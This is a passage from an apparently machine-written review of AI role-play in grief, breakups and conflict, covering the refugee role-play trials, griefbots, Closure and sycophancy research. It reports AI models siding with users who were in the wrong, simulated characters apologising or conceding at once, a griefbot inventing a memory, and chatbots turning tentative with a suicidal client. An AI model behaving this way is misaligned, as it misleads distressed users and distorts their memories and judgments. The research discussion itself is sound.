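In empty-chair work, the father can also be unapologetic, and the daughter reached a resolution even in the version of the dialogue where he never softened. Closure's characters are designed to always apologise, so that ending isn't possible. A user who feels better only because the simulated person was sorry may feel worse again if the real person gets in touch and isn't sorry.

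People who lead or help with human role-play also invent lines. Paul did so in his role feedback, and AVATAR therapists do so when they have the voice concede. But the daughter could treat Paul's line as a group member's suggestion, and the AVATAR therapist normally matches the concessions to the patient's progress. Closure's characters, by contrast, apologised before the user had said anything about what hurt.

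### Help with a breakup without playing the ex

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot called overit that asks about a former partner but never speaks as them. It focuses on beliefs the user formed because of the breakup, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough".

In a conversation of about 20 minutes, the chatbot first asks what happened and how the user feels. It then looks for a painful belief and asks about the evidence for and against it. Next, it asks "what if" questions that suggest other explanations, and at the end the user says what seems different now. Models tend to agree with users when they should challenge them, so the researchers split the work between two calls to the same model. One writes the reply, and the other checks whether the conversation has identified a belief and challenged it. The chatbot can't ask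 the "what if" questions until it has found at least one painful belief.

The researchers randomly assigned 121 adults to the chatbot and 133 to questionnaires alone. The participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and their breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average. A week after the session, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among those who used the chatbot and 3.7 points among the others (*d* = 0.70). About five weeks after the session, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points (*d* = 0.26).

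The chatbot users kept their improvement, which the paper's title calls a "sustained" reduction in distress, but by then the comparison group had closed more than half of the gap. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was coming anyway. Several weeks of reduced distress would still be worthwhile for someone who can't sleep.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. A third of the participants didn't complete the one-week follow-up, and the researchers added the later follow-up after planning the trial. The comparison group had no conversation, so a chatbot that only listened sympathetically might have worked as well.

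Straight after the session, the researchers asked participants whether they had had a sudden insight, which is close to reflection. The chatbot users were 44 percentage points more likely to say yes. One wrote, "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship", and now saw that someone they trusted had failed them. Reported insight statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect on distress at one week. However, people who already felt better may have been more willing to call something an insight, and the researchers didn't check whether participants still held the new view five weeks later.

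These results suggest that a chatbot can ease the distress of a breakup without making up the other person's reasons. They don't prove that a simulated ex is worse, because no trial has compared overit with an app like Closure. Researchers could compare them fairly by randomly assigning people to one or the other, then asking them a month later how distressed they were and why they thought the relationship had ended.

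### Talking to the dead

Companies and users also build chatbots, called griefbots or deadbots, that imitate someone who has died. They give a model the dead person's messages, their own descriptions of the person and sometimes voice recordings, and the model answers in that person's style. In *Non-death loss and GenAI*, Manevich and Haber (2026) describe traditional mourning as a move from an outward relationship to an inward one based on memories. A griefbot again gives the mourner someone outside their own memory to talk to.

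For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such a bot for between one month and two years. Most had lost a parent or grandparent, and most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. The majority said the bot brought them relief. They could talk to it at any hour without wearing out their friends. One participant's friend had told them, "What's done is done".

One woman felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that dying might be better for her. She said of talking to the simulated grandmother, "It felt like she was forgiving me". She knew it wasn't real but felt much better. Yvonne, in Kellermann's psychodrama example, had to take her dead mother's place and decide about forgiveness herself, whereas the model supplied it for the granddaughter.

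Users also shaped how the bot played the dead person. When a simulated father sounded wrong, his daughter told him, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way," much as a protagonist in psychodrama teaches an auxiliary how to play a role. But she also left out how stern and stubborn he had been, and said she would "gradually forget" those traits because she didn't want him to become like that. A bot like this may comfort someone who misses a loving father, but it would be little use to someone with unfinished business, because it leaves out the behaviour they need to confront.

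Another participant showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The participant couldn't remember this and could no longer ask her grandmother, so she was left wondering whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. Li and Lan warn that such replies could distort people's memories, and that relying on the bot for too long might help them avoid facing the loss.

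Many users were wary of becoming dependent. One was afraid of treating the bot as his friend and then being hurt again when he remembered what it was. The bots' mistakes sometimes helped by breaking the illusion. All 26 users came from online communities that discuss digital mourning and had kept using a bot for at least a month, so people who tried one and found it upsetting are probably missing from the sample.

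*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) compared a bot that spoke as the dead person with one that described the person in the third person. Each participant tried both, in random order. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?* reports that the 16 participants were "largely positive" about the experience. The third-person version is a useful alternative because it can help someone remember a grandmother without inventing things for her to say, though it could still get facts about her wrong. According to The Debrief, the researchers next plan to study the psychological risks and benefits of prolonged use.

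It isn't clear whether most mourners would use a griefbot for long. Undark (2024) describes an earlier interview study in which most people talked to the simulated characters for less than a year, mainly while their grief was most intense. Manevich and Haber cite a study in which people who wanted to keep up a digital bond with the dead had more symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. The people who are grieving hardest may also be the ones who most want a bot, so this doesn't show that griefbots prolong grief.

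There appears to be no controlled study comparing grief in people who use griefbots with grief in people who don't. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, reports reductions in grief and depression, but it also covers online therapy, support groups and memorials, so those benefits can't be credited to bots that imitate the dead. There is better evidence for using the empty chair with grief, from the trial with Bosnian women, in which nobody invented the husbands' answers.

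Manevich and Haber also consider simulating people who are still alive, such as a mother with dementia as she was before her illness. They know of no such bot yet, but they rate the risk of it replacing contact with the real person as high, and the same risk for a bot of someone who has died as low. Their concern would also apply to the daughter, whose father is alive. A simulated father who always has time for her could make it easier to put off ringing the real one.

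### Keeping the real person involved

Technology can also help two people look at a quarrel together, so that each can correct the other's assumptions. Yong, Cui and colleagues (2024) did this without a language model in *A Change of Scenery*. They asked 26 couples to discuss a real conflict, such as money or jealousy, for about ten minutes. In half of the couples, one partner wore a 360-degree camera on their head. Up to a week later, the other partner put on a virtual reality headset and relived the discussion from the wearer's position. In the remaining couples, one partner watched an ordinary video of both people side by side. Each couple then discussed the same conflict again.

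Reliving the conversation resembles one half of a role reversal. The viewer sits in the partner's place and sees her own face and hears her own words and tone of voice, but doesn't speak as the partner. One woman had been frustrated for years by her husband's habit of moving his hands when he was nervous. Watching herself from his seat, she felt nervous too, because of "how absolute and sure" she sounded. She had thought he was the main reason they communicated badly, but now saw how often she listed his faults. A man who had wanted separate finances changed his mind after hearing his wife's argument from her position.

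In the second discussion, the virtual reality couples were more likely to build on each other's positive behaviour and less likely to make each other angrier. On a nine-point scale, these positive exchanges rose by 2.7 points in the virtual reality group and 0.2 in the video group. Negative exchanges fell by 1.6 points in the virtual reality group but rose by 0.7 in the video group. The partners who had worn the headset also became more supportive and better at solving problems.

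These differences are large, but two of the researchers scored the recordings, and they would have seen which group a couple was in from the camera on one partner's head in the first discussion. The researchers did not follow up later. The headset didn't make people more accurate at rating what their partner had felt. The woman who noticed her own tone may have learned more about herself than about her husband, and that may have been enough to improve the next conversation.

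*ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for couples who have quarrelled by text, in which each partner has the final say on their own feelings. A model picks out 5 to 12 moments from the chat and guesses what each person was feeling but didn't write. Each partner corrects the guesses about themselves, then those about the other person, without seeing the other's corrections. When both have finished, they watch the quarrel together as a scene between two cartoon figures, with the edited thoughts in bubbles above their heads. Cards then compare what each person felt with what the other had assumed.

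Ten couples in China tried it with real quarrels that were more than a week old. One woman had taken "let's cool down for a bit" to mean a long silence, but her partner had meant a short pause to collect himself. Another couple found a misunderstanding in a quarrel they thought they had settled ten days earlier. In both cases the correction came from the person whose feelings were in question, which can't happen with a simulated father. Eyal, Steffel and Epley's experiments support this approach, because people became more accurate when they got the other person's perspective directly instead of imagining it.

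The model's mistakes could be useful. One participant said that people may not know the right answer, "but they know very clearly what is wrong". Another replaced the model's account of her grievance with a plea for her partner to hurry up and say he cared. But participants accepted without changes 65 percent of the guesses about themselves and 69 percent of those about their partner. They could check the guesses about themselves against memory, but may have accepted those about their partner because they sounded plausible. Only the comparison afterwards could show whether the guesses about the partner were right.

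After the session, participants felt more confident that they understood their partner (the median rose from 4.2 to 5.3 out of 7) and more concerned for them. Their scores on a general measure of perspective-taking also rose, but not significantly. The study had no comparison group, so calmly rereading the chat for an hour might have helped as much. The researchers also didn't study the couples' later quarrels, and one participant predicted that "the next time it happens I'll still be the same way". Some found the editing tedious, and one felt that a third party had intruded on something private.

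The researchers excluded couples with partner violence or severe psychological distress, because revealing private thoughts could be dangerous without professional support. *ASIDE* also needs two willing people. One participant thought that agreeing to take part "solves half of it", but the daughter can't get her father to agree. She could still ask him one question by letter, such as what he remembers about the day she came to the kitchen. His answer might be short or unkind, but she would know it came from him.

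## The refugee role-play trials: the user speaks as someone else

In most of the AI systems described so far, the model plays the other person and users remain themselves. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* reports on three experiments in which participants instead spoke as a refugee while a model guided them with questions. The experiments included 1,358 people and are the closest large test of the first half of role reversal with AI.

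It still differs from the daughter's case. The researchers wanted to change attitudes toward a group, not to treat anyone or settle a personal conflict. The refugee was invented, so participants had no history with the person they played, and nobody played the participant.

### Twelve turns as a refugee

The researchers registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned people to six conditions. In the role-play, participants spoke as a refugee. In the empathy dialogue, they spoke as themselves while the model encouraged them to imagine what refugees feel. In the reflective interview, they answered questions about their own beliefs and the reasons for them, and the model offered no new facts. In the debunking chat, the model corrected misconceptions. A neutral group chatted about cats and dogs, and the last group read a leaflet of facts instead of using a chatbot. Participants who used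 the chatbot knew they were talking to an AI.

Suppose Martin, an invented British participant who thinks his country takes in too many refugees, gets the role-play. The model explains the exercise and waits until he is ready. Then it describes him leaving home because of a conflict and asks, "What's going through your mind?" Martin types that he is wondering whether he locked the door. Each scene has a second turn for reflection, in which the model can ask about his answer but must not describe anything new. In that turn, Martin writes that locking the door would mean he expected to come back.

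The six scenes have two turns each and cover leaving, travelling, crossing a border, waiting, a first act of kindness and starting over. If Martin breaks off to say that half the people in the queue are only after benefits, the model is instructed to respond with curiosity and lead him back into the role. It must never speak as the refugee. After the last scene, it asks him to step out of the role and say what he learned or felt about being a refugee.

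The psychodrama director did something similar when she kept the daughter in her father's chair and interviewed her as him. The daughter already knew what had happened in the kitchen, but Martin has never fled a war, so the model has to supply the events. The researchers chose the scenes and revised their instructions with people who had volunteered with refugees. None of the six scenes calls for the refugee to do anything a sceptic might object to, so Martin is playing someone who is easy to sympathise with.

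### What changed straight away

Study 1 had 554 participants in the United Kingdom, and Study 2 had 250 in Kenya, fewer than half the number the researchers had planned. In both, people answered the same questions before and after. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many more points each group gained than the cats-and-dogs group.

| Condition | Rounds | Support for refugees, UK | Policy, UK | Support for refugees, Kenya | Policy, Kenya |
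|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 12 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Empathy dialogue | 6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Reflective interview | 6 | 2.9 | 1.0 (not significant) | 5.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Debunking | 6 | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) | 6.9 | 6.4 |

In the UK, the role-play raised both scores significantly more than any of the other three conversations did. In Kenya, debunking had about the same effect as the role-play on the policy score, and its effect on the support score was not significantly smaller.

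The leaflet is a stricter comparison than a chat about pets. In the UK, the role-play beat the leaflet by 7.5 points on support but by only 2.8 on policy, and the policy difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Reading a page of facts therefore seems to have produced about half of the policy gain.

The third outcome, perceptions of refugees, didn't change significantly in any group. Its questions cover whether refugees take jobs and benefits, cause crime or make terrorism more likely, and whether the country should grant asylum to more people and guard its borders more closely. British participants did become more supportive on the policy questions after the role-play, but those are mostly about whether the government should help refugees with housing, work and health care.

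The support score covers how worried people are about the challenges refugees face, how responsible they feel for supporting refugees, and how much they try to understand people from other backgrounds. It also seems to include how easily they can imagine being a refugee, because the median score at the follow-up in Study 3 was 52.5. One person can get that score by averaging four whole-number answers but not three, and the question about imagining is the only suitable one left in the questionnaire.

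If so, part of the gain in "support" may just mean that people found it easier to imagine themselves as refugees after doing so for twelve turns. A rise of 20 points on that question alone would raise the overall score by 5. The researchers could settle this by reporting the results for each question separately.

### Did it make people reflect?

In Study 1, the role-play raised support by 6.8 points more than the reflective interview did, though the interview was meant to prompt self-reflection. Participants also rated how much the conversation had made them reflect or think more deeply about the topic. The role-play group averaged 70 out of 100, while the interview group averaged 48, the same as people who had talked about cats and dogs.

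Half of the role-play's turns were for reflection, so its participants got about as many reflective questions as the interview group, plus six scenes to think about. It may be easier to reflect on a particular moment, even an imagined one, than on one's opinions in general. The role-play group didn't enjoy the conversation more than the other groups did, so enjoyment alone probably doesn't explain the high rating.

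The rating still only shows that people felt they had reflected. The tests suggested earlier for distinguishing release from reflection also require them to put a new understanding into words. The researchers asked participants to write down their thoughts about refugees right after the conversation and, in Study 3, again two weeks later. Raters could check these responses for a new explanation of why someone flees, or for signs that the writer was reconsidering their own attitude.

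In Wu and colleagues' experiment, students who spoke as the other person gained more insight into that person but not into themselves. The refugee role-play has the same gap, since Martin never finds out how his own opinions sound to a refugee. The researchers could address this by recording his views at the start and having a second model express them as a neighbour in the last scene, while he is still playing the refugee.

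### Length, politeness and self-report

The role-play had twice as many rounds as the other conversations about refugees, so the extra time on the subject might itself have raised support. When the researchers adjusted for how long each person had chatted in Study 2, the role-play's gain in support stayed at 12.6 points and its policy gain fell slightly, to 5.1. They couldn't do this for either British study because a server error had lost some conversation logs.

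This check is reassuring but not decisive. If nearly all the role-play chats were longer than nearly all the others, few chats of equal length can be compared, and the adjustment relies on assumptions about what a longer interview would have done. Researchers could test this directly by running a twelve-round interview.

Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. By the end of the role-play, Martin can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and in Studies 1 and 2 he has seen the questions before, so he knows which answers to raise. But the empathy dialogue had an equally obvious purpose and a much smaller effect in the UK. In Study 3, the researchers didn't ask about attitudes beforehand, and the role-play group still reported more support than the neutral group straight afterwards. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though people may feel more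 obliged to show a change after a longer and more personal exercise.

The refugee trials measured only self-reported outcomes, and participants didn't have to do anything for a refugee. One experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test. Americans either talked to a model playing a typical supporter of the opposing party or chatted about cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real supporter of the opposing party and spending three minutes contemplating their own death. Of those who had talked to the simulated supporter, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about pets. The researchers in the refugee trials could have asked participants whether they wanted to give part of their £9 payment to a refugee charity.

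### A day in someone else's job

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Day in Their Shoes*, tested a similar idea with interactive fiction, a text story in which the reader decides what the main character does. They randomly assigned 100 people in China to spend a simulated day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver. GPT-4o described each situation, offered possible responses and continued the story from the player's choice. The day included trouble at home and other people's prejudice against the job, and ended with a summary and questions for reflection.

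Yuan and colleagues had four workers from each occupation try the story and suggest corrections. One police officer pointed out that ordinary officers in China don't issue parking fines, so the researchers changed the instructions.

After the story, players rated their understanding of the job higher than before. Those who played janitors or caregivers also rated the job's value to society higher, but the changes for those who played police officers or firefighters were not significant, perhaps because people already respected those jobs. Most of the scale measures how familiar players feel with the work, not how much they stigmatize it. It also doesn't test whether they learned anything true, although the researchers could have checked the answers to some questions, such as those about working hours.

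The study had no group that skipped the story, so players may have given higher ratings because they had just read about the job and were answering the same questions again. Yuan and colleagues measured empathy and closeness to the workers only afterwards, so those scores can't show a change. One player thought the dangers in the firefighter story might reinforce a stereotype and put people off the job even as they felt more empathy. The researchers did no follow-up, so this study doesn't help show whether the effects of the refugee role-play last.

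### Two weeks later

Study 3 tested 554 people in the UK and questioned 521 of them again after two weeks. The table compares the role-play with the chat about pets. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the role-play made no difference. The researchers adjusted it upward because they tested four kinds of conversation, any of which might look effective by chance. They had decided in advance to count results below 0.05 as significant.

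| Outcome | Straight after | Two weeks later | Change among people who answered both times (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for refugees | +7.7 (*p* = 0.023) | +5.9 (*p* = 0.118) | −2.8 (−6.3 to +0.6) |
| Policy | +7.6 (*p* = 0.177) | +9.6 (*p* = 0.070) | +0.6 (−3.1 to +4.3) |

The figures don't establish that the effect on support faded, or that the effect on policy lasted or grew. The effect on support was significant at first and not later, but the last column is consistent with losing most of the original 7.7 points or none of them. The effect on policy appeared to grow mostly because the group of people who answered changed. Among people who answered both times, the difference hardly moved.

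That stability is not good evidence of a lasting effect either. The researchers didn't measure attitudes before the conversation, so they can't tell whether the role-play group already favoured more generous policies. Random assignment makes a large initial difference unlikely, but with about 90 people in each group, a difference of several points could easily arise by chance. People who favoured generous policies in January would probably still favour them two weeks later, which would look like a lasting effect of the role-play.

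The researchers left the earlier questions out of Study 3 because answering them might influence what people say later. Without them, the uncertainty around the role-play's effect on support was about twice as large as in Study 1, although the two studies had the same number of participants. In Study 1, comparing each person's second answer with their first had removed most of the variation between people who like refugees and people who don't.

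The researchers estimate that a new study would need about 200 people in the role-play and 200 in the neutral chat to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on policy after two weeks. This assumes that the true effect is as large as the one they observed (*d* = 0.31). By the same calculation, Study 3 had only a little over a 40 percent chance, so it could easily have missed a real effect. But small studies can also overestimate effects by luck, and if the true effect is half as large, a new study would need about 800 people in each group.

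### How long such changes can last

An experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues gives a clearer answer about whether an effect lasts. They had 1,104 Democrats talk for five minutes either to a model playing a Republican or to one discussing cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, the first group felt 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the second (*d* = 0.46). A week later the difference was 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.5. The researchers had measured warmth beforehand and kept 924 people for the follow-up, so they could tell that most of the effect had faded. In Study 3 of the refugee trials, the interval for support after two weeks ran from −0.2 to 12.1, which is too wide to show how much of the effect remained.

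The Democrats spoke as themselves and for a shorter time, so their result doesn't predict what happens after a role-play. But the immediate effect on them was about as large as the refugee role-play's effect on support in Study 1 (*d* = 0.45), and most of it disappeared within a week, so a large immediate change is a poor reason to expect a lasting one.

Some brief conversations do have longer effects. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested doorstep conversations of about ten minutes with voters in South Florida. Canvassers asked one group to recall being judged for being different and to consider how that might resemble a transgender person's experience. Another group talked about recycling. Three months later, the first group was still more accepting of transgender people than the second. Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos (2018), in *Seeing the World Through the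 Other's Eye*, found that an online perspective-taking game reduced prejudice against Roma people in Hungary for at least a month.

In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) left out the requests to take someone else's perspective in three field studies, and the conversations worked just as well. Hearing about the other group's experiences was enough for a lasting effect, so the canvassing result doesn't show that perspective-taking makes the effect last.

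The refugee role-play may work the same way, because Martin reads a good deal about fleeing a war in the model's messages while he speaks as a refugee. Comparing the role-play with the leaflet can't rule this out, since the leaflet contained statistics and general facts instead of one person's story. A better comparison group would read the same six scenes about somebody else and answer the reflective questions as themselves. If they changed as much as Martin did, speaking as the refugee would have added little.

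## Which conditions of human-led therapy carry over to a model

The refugee role-play had a guide, a fixed order of scenes and a last turn in which participants stepped out of the role. Developers can evidently write some of the structure of a human-led session into a model's instructions. In practice, the daughter might be choosing between asking a chatbot to play her father tonight and waiting three weeks for a therapist who uses a model in the session. The table compares these two options.

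| Condition | Model alone | Model with a therapist | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and preparing the client | Partly: it can ask questions and give warnings | Yes | Weak: mostly clinical opinion |
| A director separate from the character | Partly: a second model can direct | Yes | Fair: several working systems, few comparisons |
| Adjusting to signs of distress | Only to signs that reach it, usually as text | Yes | Fair: comparisons with human helpers, but on scripted clients and older models |
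| A character who resists as the real person would | Not reliably | Not reliably, though client and therapist can correct it | Good that models are too cooperative, poor on how well they play a particular person |
| Witnesses | No | One person, but no group | Weak: opinion, interviews and one indirect experiment |
| Closing and leaving the role | Partly: it can prompt her to leave but can't see whether she has | Yes | Weak: little testing of what de-roling achieves |
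| Care afterwards | Reminders and warnings only | Yes | Weak: mostly clinical opinion |
| Someone accountable | No licensed professional | Yes, the therapist | Good: it follows from how professions regulate therapists |

A "yes" in the third column means that a therapist is there to do the job, though not every therapist does it well. That column also has little direct evidence behind it. DIVI had one volunteer, and in the AVATAR trials a therapist spoke as the voice. In *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how to divide the work between therapist and model. They list eight functions they expect to stay with therapists, including challenging the client, setting the pace and answering for decisions. They base the list on theory and their own clinical experience, and present it as hypotheses to test. As clinical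 psychologists, they also have a professional interest in which functions stay with therapists.

### Choosing the client and directing the scene

If the daughter's father had abused her, a director might decide that she shouldn't play him at all, as Karp did with one client. A chatbot usually starts the exercise with anyone who opens it. Developers could add screening questions. Cross and colleagues think models can collect a client's history and goals and notice what is missing, but they leave it to the therapist to judge when the account is unreliable. If the app turns the daughter away and she tries again with milder answers, the model has only her own account to go on.

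Directing is easier to hand over to a model. *First, Do No Harm* (2025) proposes a training system for new counsellors in which simulated patients let them repeat their mistakes, while an AI supervisor points out which ethical principle they have breached and why. A similar supervisor could stop the scene in the kitchen once the daughter had shouted the same sentence five times. However, it would have to work from what she typed, and if the same model also played her father, it might miss the same things in both roles. Mira had this problem in Meir's session, where one model wrote both her lines and Amos's.

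### Why a simulated father gives in

Developers often test AI systems on customers played by other models, because testing with real customers is slow and expensive. The simulated customers stay polite and keep working toward the goal even when a real person would get annoyed and leave. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this "assistant bias" inside the model.

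The researchers took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and had a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the model's average internal state as the assistant from its average internal state as the user. Because both sets of reflections covered the same conversations, this left mostly the difference between the two roles. The researchers could add this difference back while the model was writing to push it toward the user's role. When the model had to ask for help with flat-pack furniture, it wrote two short sentences with the push. Without it, the model asked the assistant to review the manual, organise the parts and guide it through each step.

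They also had the model play a struggling maths student and compared its messages with those of real students.

| Messages showing | Real students | Model with basic instructions | Model pushed hard toward the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

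With basic instructions, the model expressed doubt slightly more often than real students and asked twice as many questions, but it hardly ever misunderstood anything. Instructions that pushed it harder brought its rate of misunderstanding close to the students' rate, but also made it express far too much doubt and make too many mistakes.

A father played like this might admit he was confused and ask his daughter to explain, which she has wanted from him for four years. Her real father reaches for the radio instead. Models are also poor at predicting when someone will give up on a conversation. Jeong and colleagues tested this on 735 chats that real users had abandoned, and the best model found the right moment in only 10.7 percent.

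A fuller description helped more than the push did. The researchers told the model how a particular student wrote, behaved and learned, and how long the student's messages were, and they instructed it to reason before answering. Its overall resemblance to the real students rose from 2.6 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash improved similarly. Adding a strong push to a description reduced the resemblance, because the general user role overrode the individual student's traits. The internal signal for the user's role also weakened over longer conversations, whichever description the model had. A simulated father might therefore start out gruff but become quite reasonable by the thirtieth message.

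Most of these results come from one small model, and other models did much of the scoring. The maths student also has no conflict with his tutor. But the results fit what *ANIMASK* found about fictional characters.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with more recent models and real users in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*. Their system, Rehearsim, lets researchers practise interviews with simulated people before meeting real ones. It bases each character on published studies and divides the characters between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, partly to reduce sycophancy. A separate checker flags answers that miss the question, contradict earlier ones or invent personal details.

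Twenty-one researchers interviewed simulated people, and nine worried that the interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulty. One said the answers "covered everything", so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions, whereas real people tell their stories "bit by bit". A simulated person told to be hesitant began every answer with "um". A researcher who studies Deaf and hard-of-hearing people got little practice in rephrasing her questions because the characters were too fluent. Another said "the real world is messy" and asked for curt, unhelpful answers.

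The checker didn't prevent this because it checked for errors, and a full and friendly answer isn't one. For the daughter's scene, it would need to flag replies in which the father explains himself too readily.

The rehearsals were still useful. One researcher learned from a simulated answer that her question wrongly assumed people know what they want to eat before they open a delivery app. But participants also found surprises easy to dismiss. When an unexpected theme came up, one said, "Oh, it's AI," instead of exploring it. The daughter could dismiss an uncomfortable reply from her simulated father in the same way, perhaps rightly.

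If a user describes her father only as "retired, proud, changes the subject when anyone cries", a model may fill the gaps with a stock figure, because many fathers on television fit that description. In *Beyond pretend-reality dualism*, Höhn, Nasir and colleagues analysed twelve role-plays between researchers and two language models. The models could hold a role and switch between roles, but they played some roles better than others and showed cultural and gender stereotypes. This was a small pilot with models from 2024 or earlier.

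### What agreement does to a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (first posted in 2025; latest version in *Science*, March 2026), Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when a model takes the user's side in a real conflict. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51 percent of cases.

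In the main experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. One version of the model endorsed their behaviour about as readily as commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of it. People who talked to the agreeable version felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, was 0.49 points lower. Their trust in the model was a little over 0.4 points higher, and they were more inclined to use it again.

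In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply. The effects were larger in these experiments, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about somebody else's quarrel. A warm, chatty style influenced these judgments no more than a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues also looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person. With the disapproving model, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent with the agreeable one.

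None of the groups got a neutral reply, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, with no follow-up. More willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement. If the daughter's father had been violent, a model that encouraged her to apologise could do more harm than one that took her side.

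These models gave advice and didn't play anyone. In role reversal, the same habit would cause trouble whichever part the model played. If it plays the father and concedes at once, the daughter hears him repeat her accusation and never has to say what she needed from him. Expressing that need was one of the steps associated with a good outcome in Greenberg and Malcolm's study.

The swap might go worse, because she is now typing as her father, and a model that tends to agree with whoever is typing will agree with him. She writes, "You'd already made up your mind," and the simulated daughter replies that she understands how hard it must have been for him to hear the news. But the real daughter stood in his kitchen with her coat on and accused him, and she swapped places partly to find out what it was like for him to be accused.

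A model that only guides her would also tend to accept her portrait of him, however unfair. She might not notice, since participants in Cheng's experiments often described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair". This argument is based on how the technique works, and the experiments here didn't compare an agreeable character with a stubborn one in an actual role reversal.

### Whether instructions can fix it

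Models don't have to agree with the user. Cheng's team needed one that disagreed, and they instructed it to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Chatbots also sometimes challenge people without being told to. For *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 American psychotherapists in the first half of 2025. One described a client who had argued with his roommate and asked ChatGPT for advice. ChatGPT suggested that he apologise. The therapist thought a client might have been very angry with her for saying the same thing, and she asked "where does that anger go?" when the suggestion comes from a computer.

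Developers can also change how they train a model. Jeong and colleagues mention teams that train models on real users' messages, so that a simulated user is no longer an assistant playing a role. Their own results show that a detailed prompt brings a character closer to a real person, though it leaves much room for improvement.

The best evidence for a separate directing step comes from *Rehearsal*, where GPT-4 became a usable opponent only after the researchers had it plan the character's strategy before each reply. But such a step doesn't always work, since the devil in *MIND* gave in quickly even with a separate strategist.

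Developers can therefore make a character resist, but making him resist as this father would is much harder. A model told only to be difficult may refuse things the father would have granted. Researchers could test how closely a character matches the real person by recruiting pairs of friends or relatives. They would build a character from one person's description of the other, and have the other person answer the same messages as the model. The first person would try to tell the two sets of answers apart, and the second could mark anything in the model's answers that they would never say.

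Human auxiliaries would not do perfectly on this test either, since most of them, like Paul, have never met the person they play.

### Noticing that she has had enough

The therapist in the invented empty-chair session responded to the client's shaking voice, shrug and silence. A text chatbot gets none of these cues, and a model with a camera and microphone would still have to judge what they meant for this client.

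In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots the same two scripted clients. One client's parents were involved in his relationship, and the other client had symptoms of depression and became suicidal. The researchers counted what each helper did and averaged the counts.

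| What the helper did | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explained something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words. This pattern suits role reversal poorly, because the useful lines there are mostly short questions that let the daughter find the answer herself.

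The therapists were also alarmed by three chatbots' replies to the suicidal client. Therapists normally avoid telling clients what to do, but become firm when someone's life is at risk. The chatbots did roughly the opposite, giving instructions about the relationship and becoming tentative about suicide. Only three of the seven gave a phone number, and two of those gave it late.

These were general-purpose chatbots from May 2024, and later models may well handle a crisis better. The scripted client sent the same next message whatever the helper wrote, so nobody could tell whether a good question would have led to a useful answer.

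*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) used 27 complete, real sessions led by trained peer counsellors, who are not licensed therapists. It kept the clients' messages and had a model write the counsellor's side. Both the counsellors and the model were meant to follow the same manual for cognitive behavioural therapy. Three clinical psychologists found that the model followed the method more closely, while the counsellors wandered into small talk. But the counsellors picked up subtle cues, whereas the model lectured, imposed solutions and often failed to tell an important remark from a trivial one. Here too, the clients had written their messages to someone other than the model, so they couldn't interrupt or correct it.

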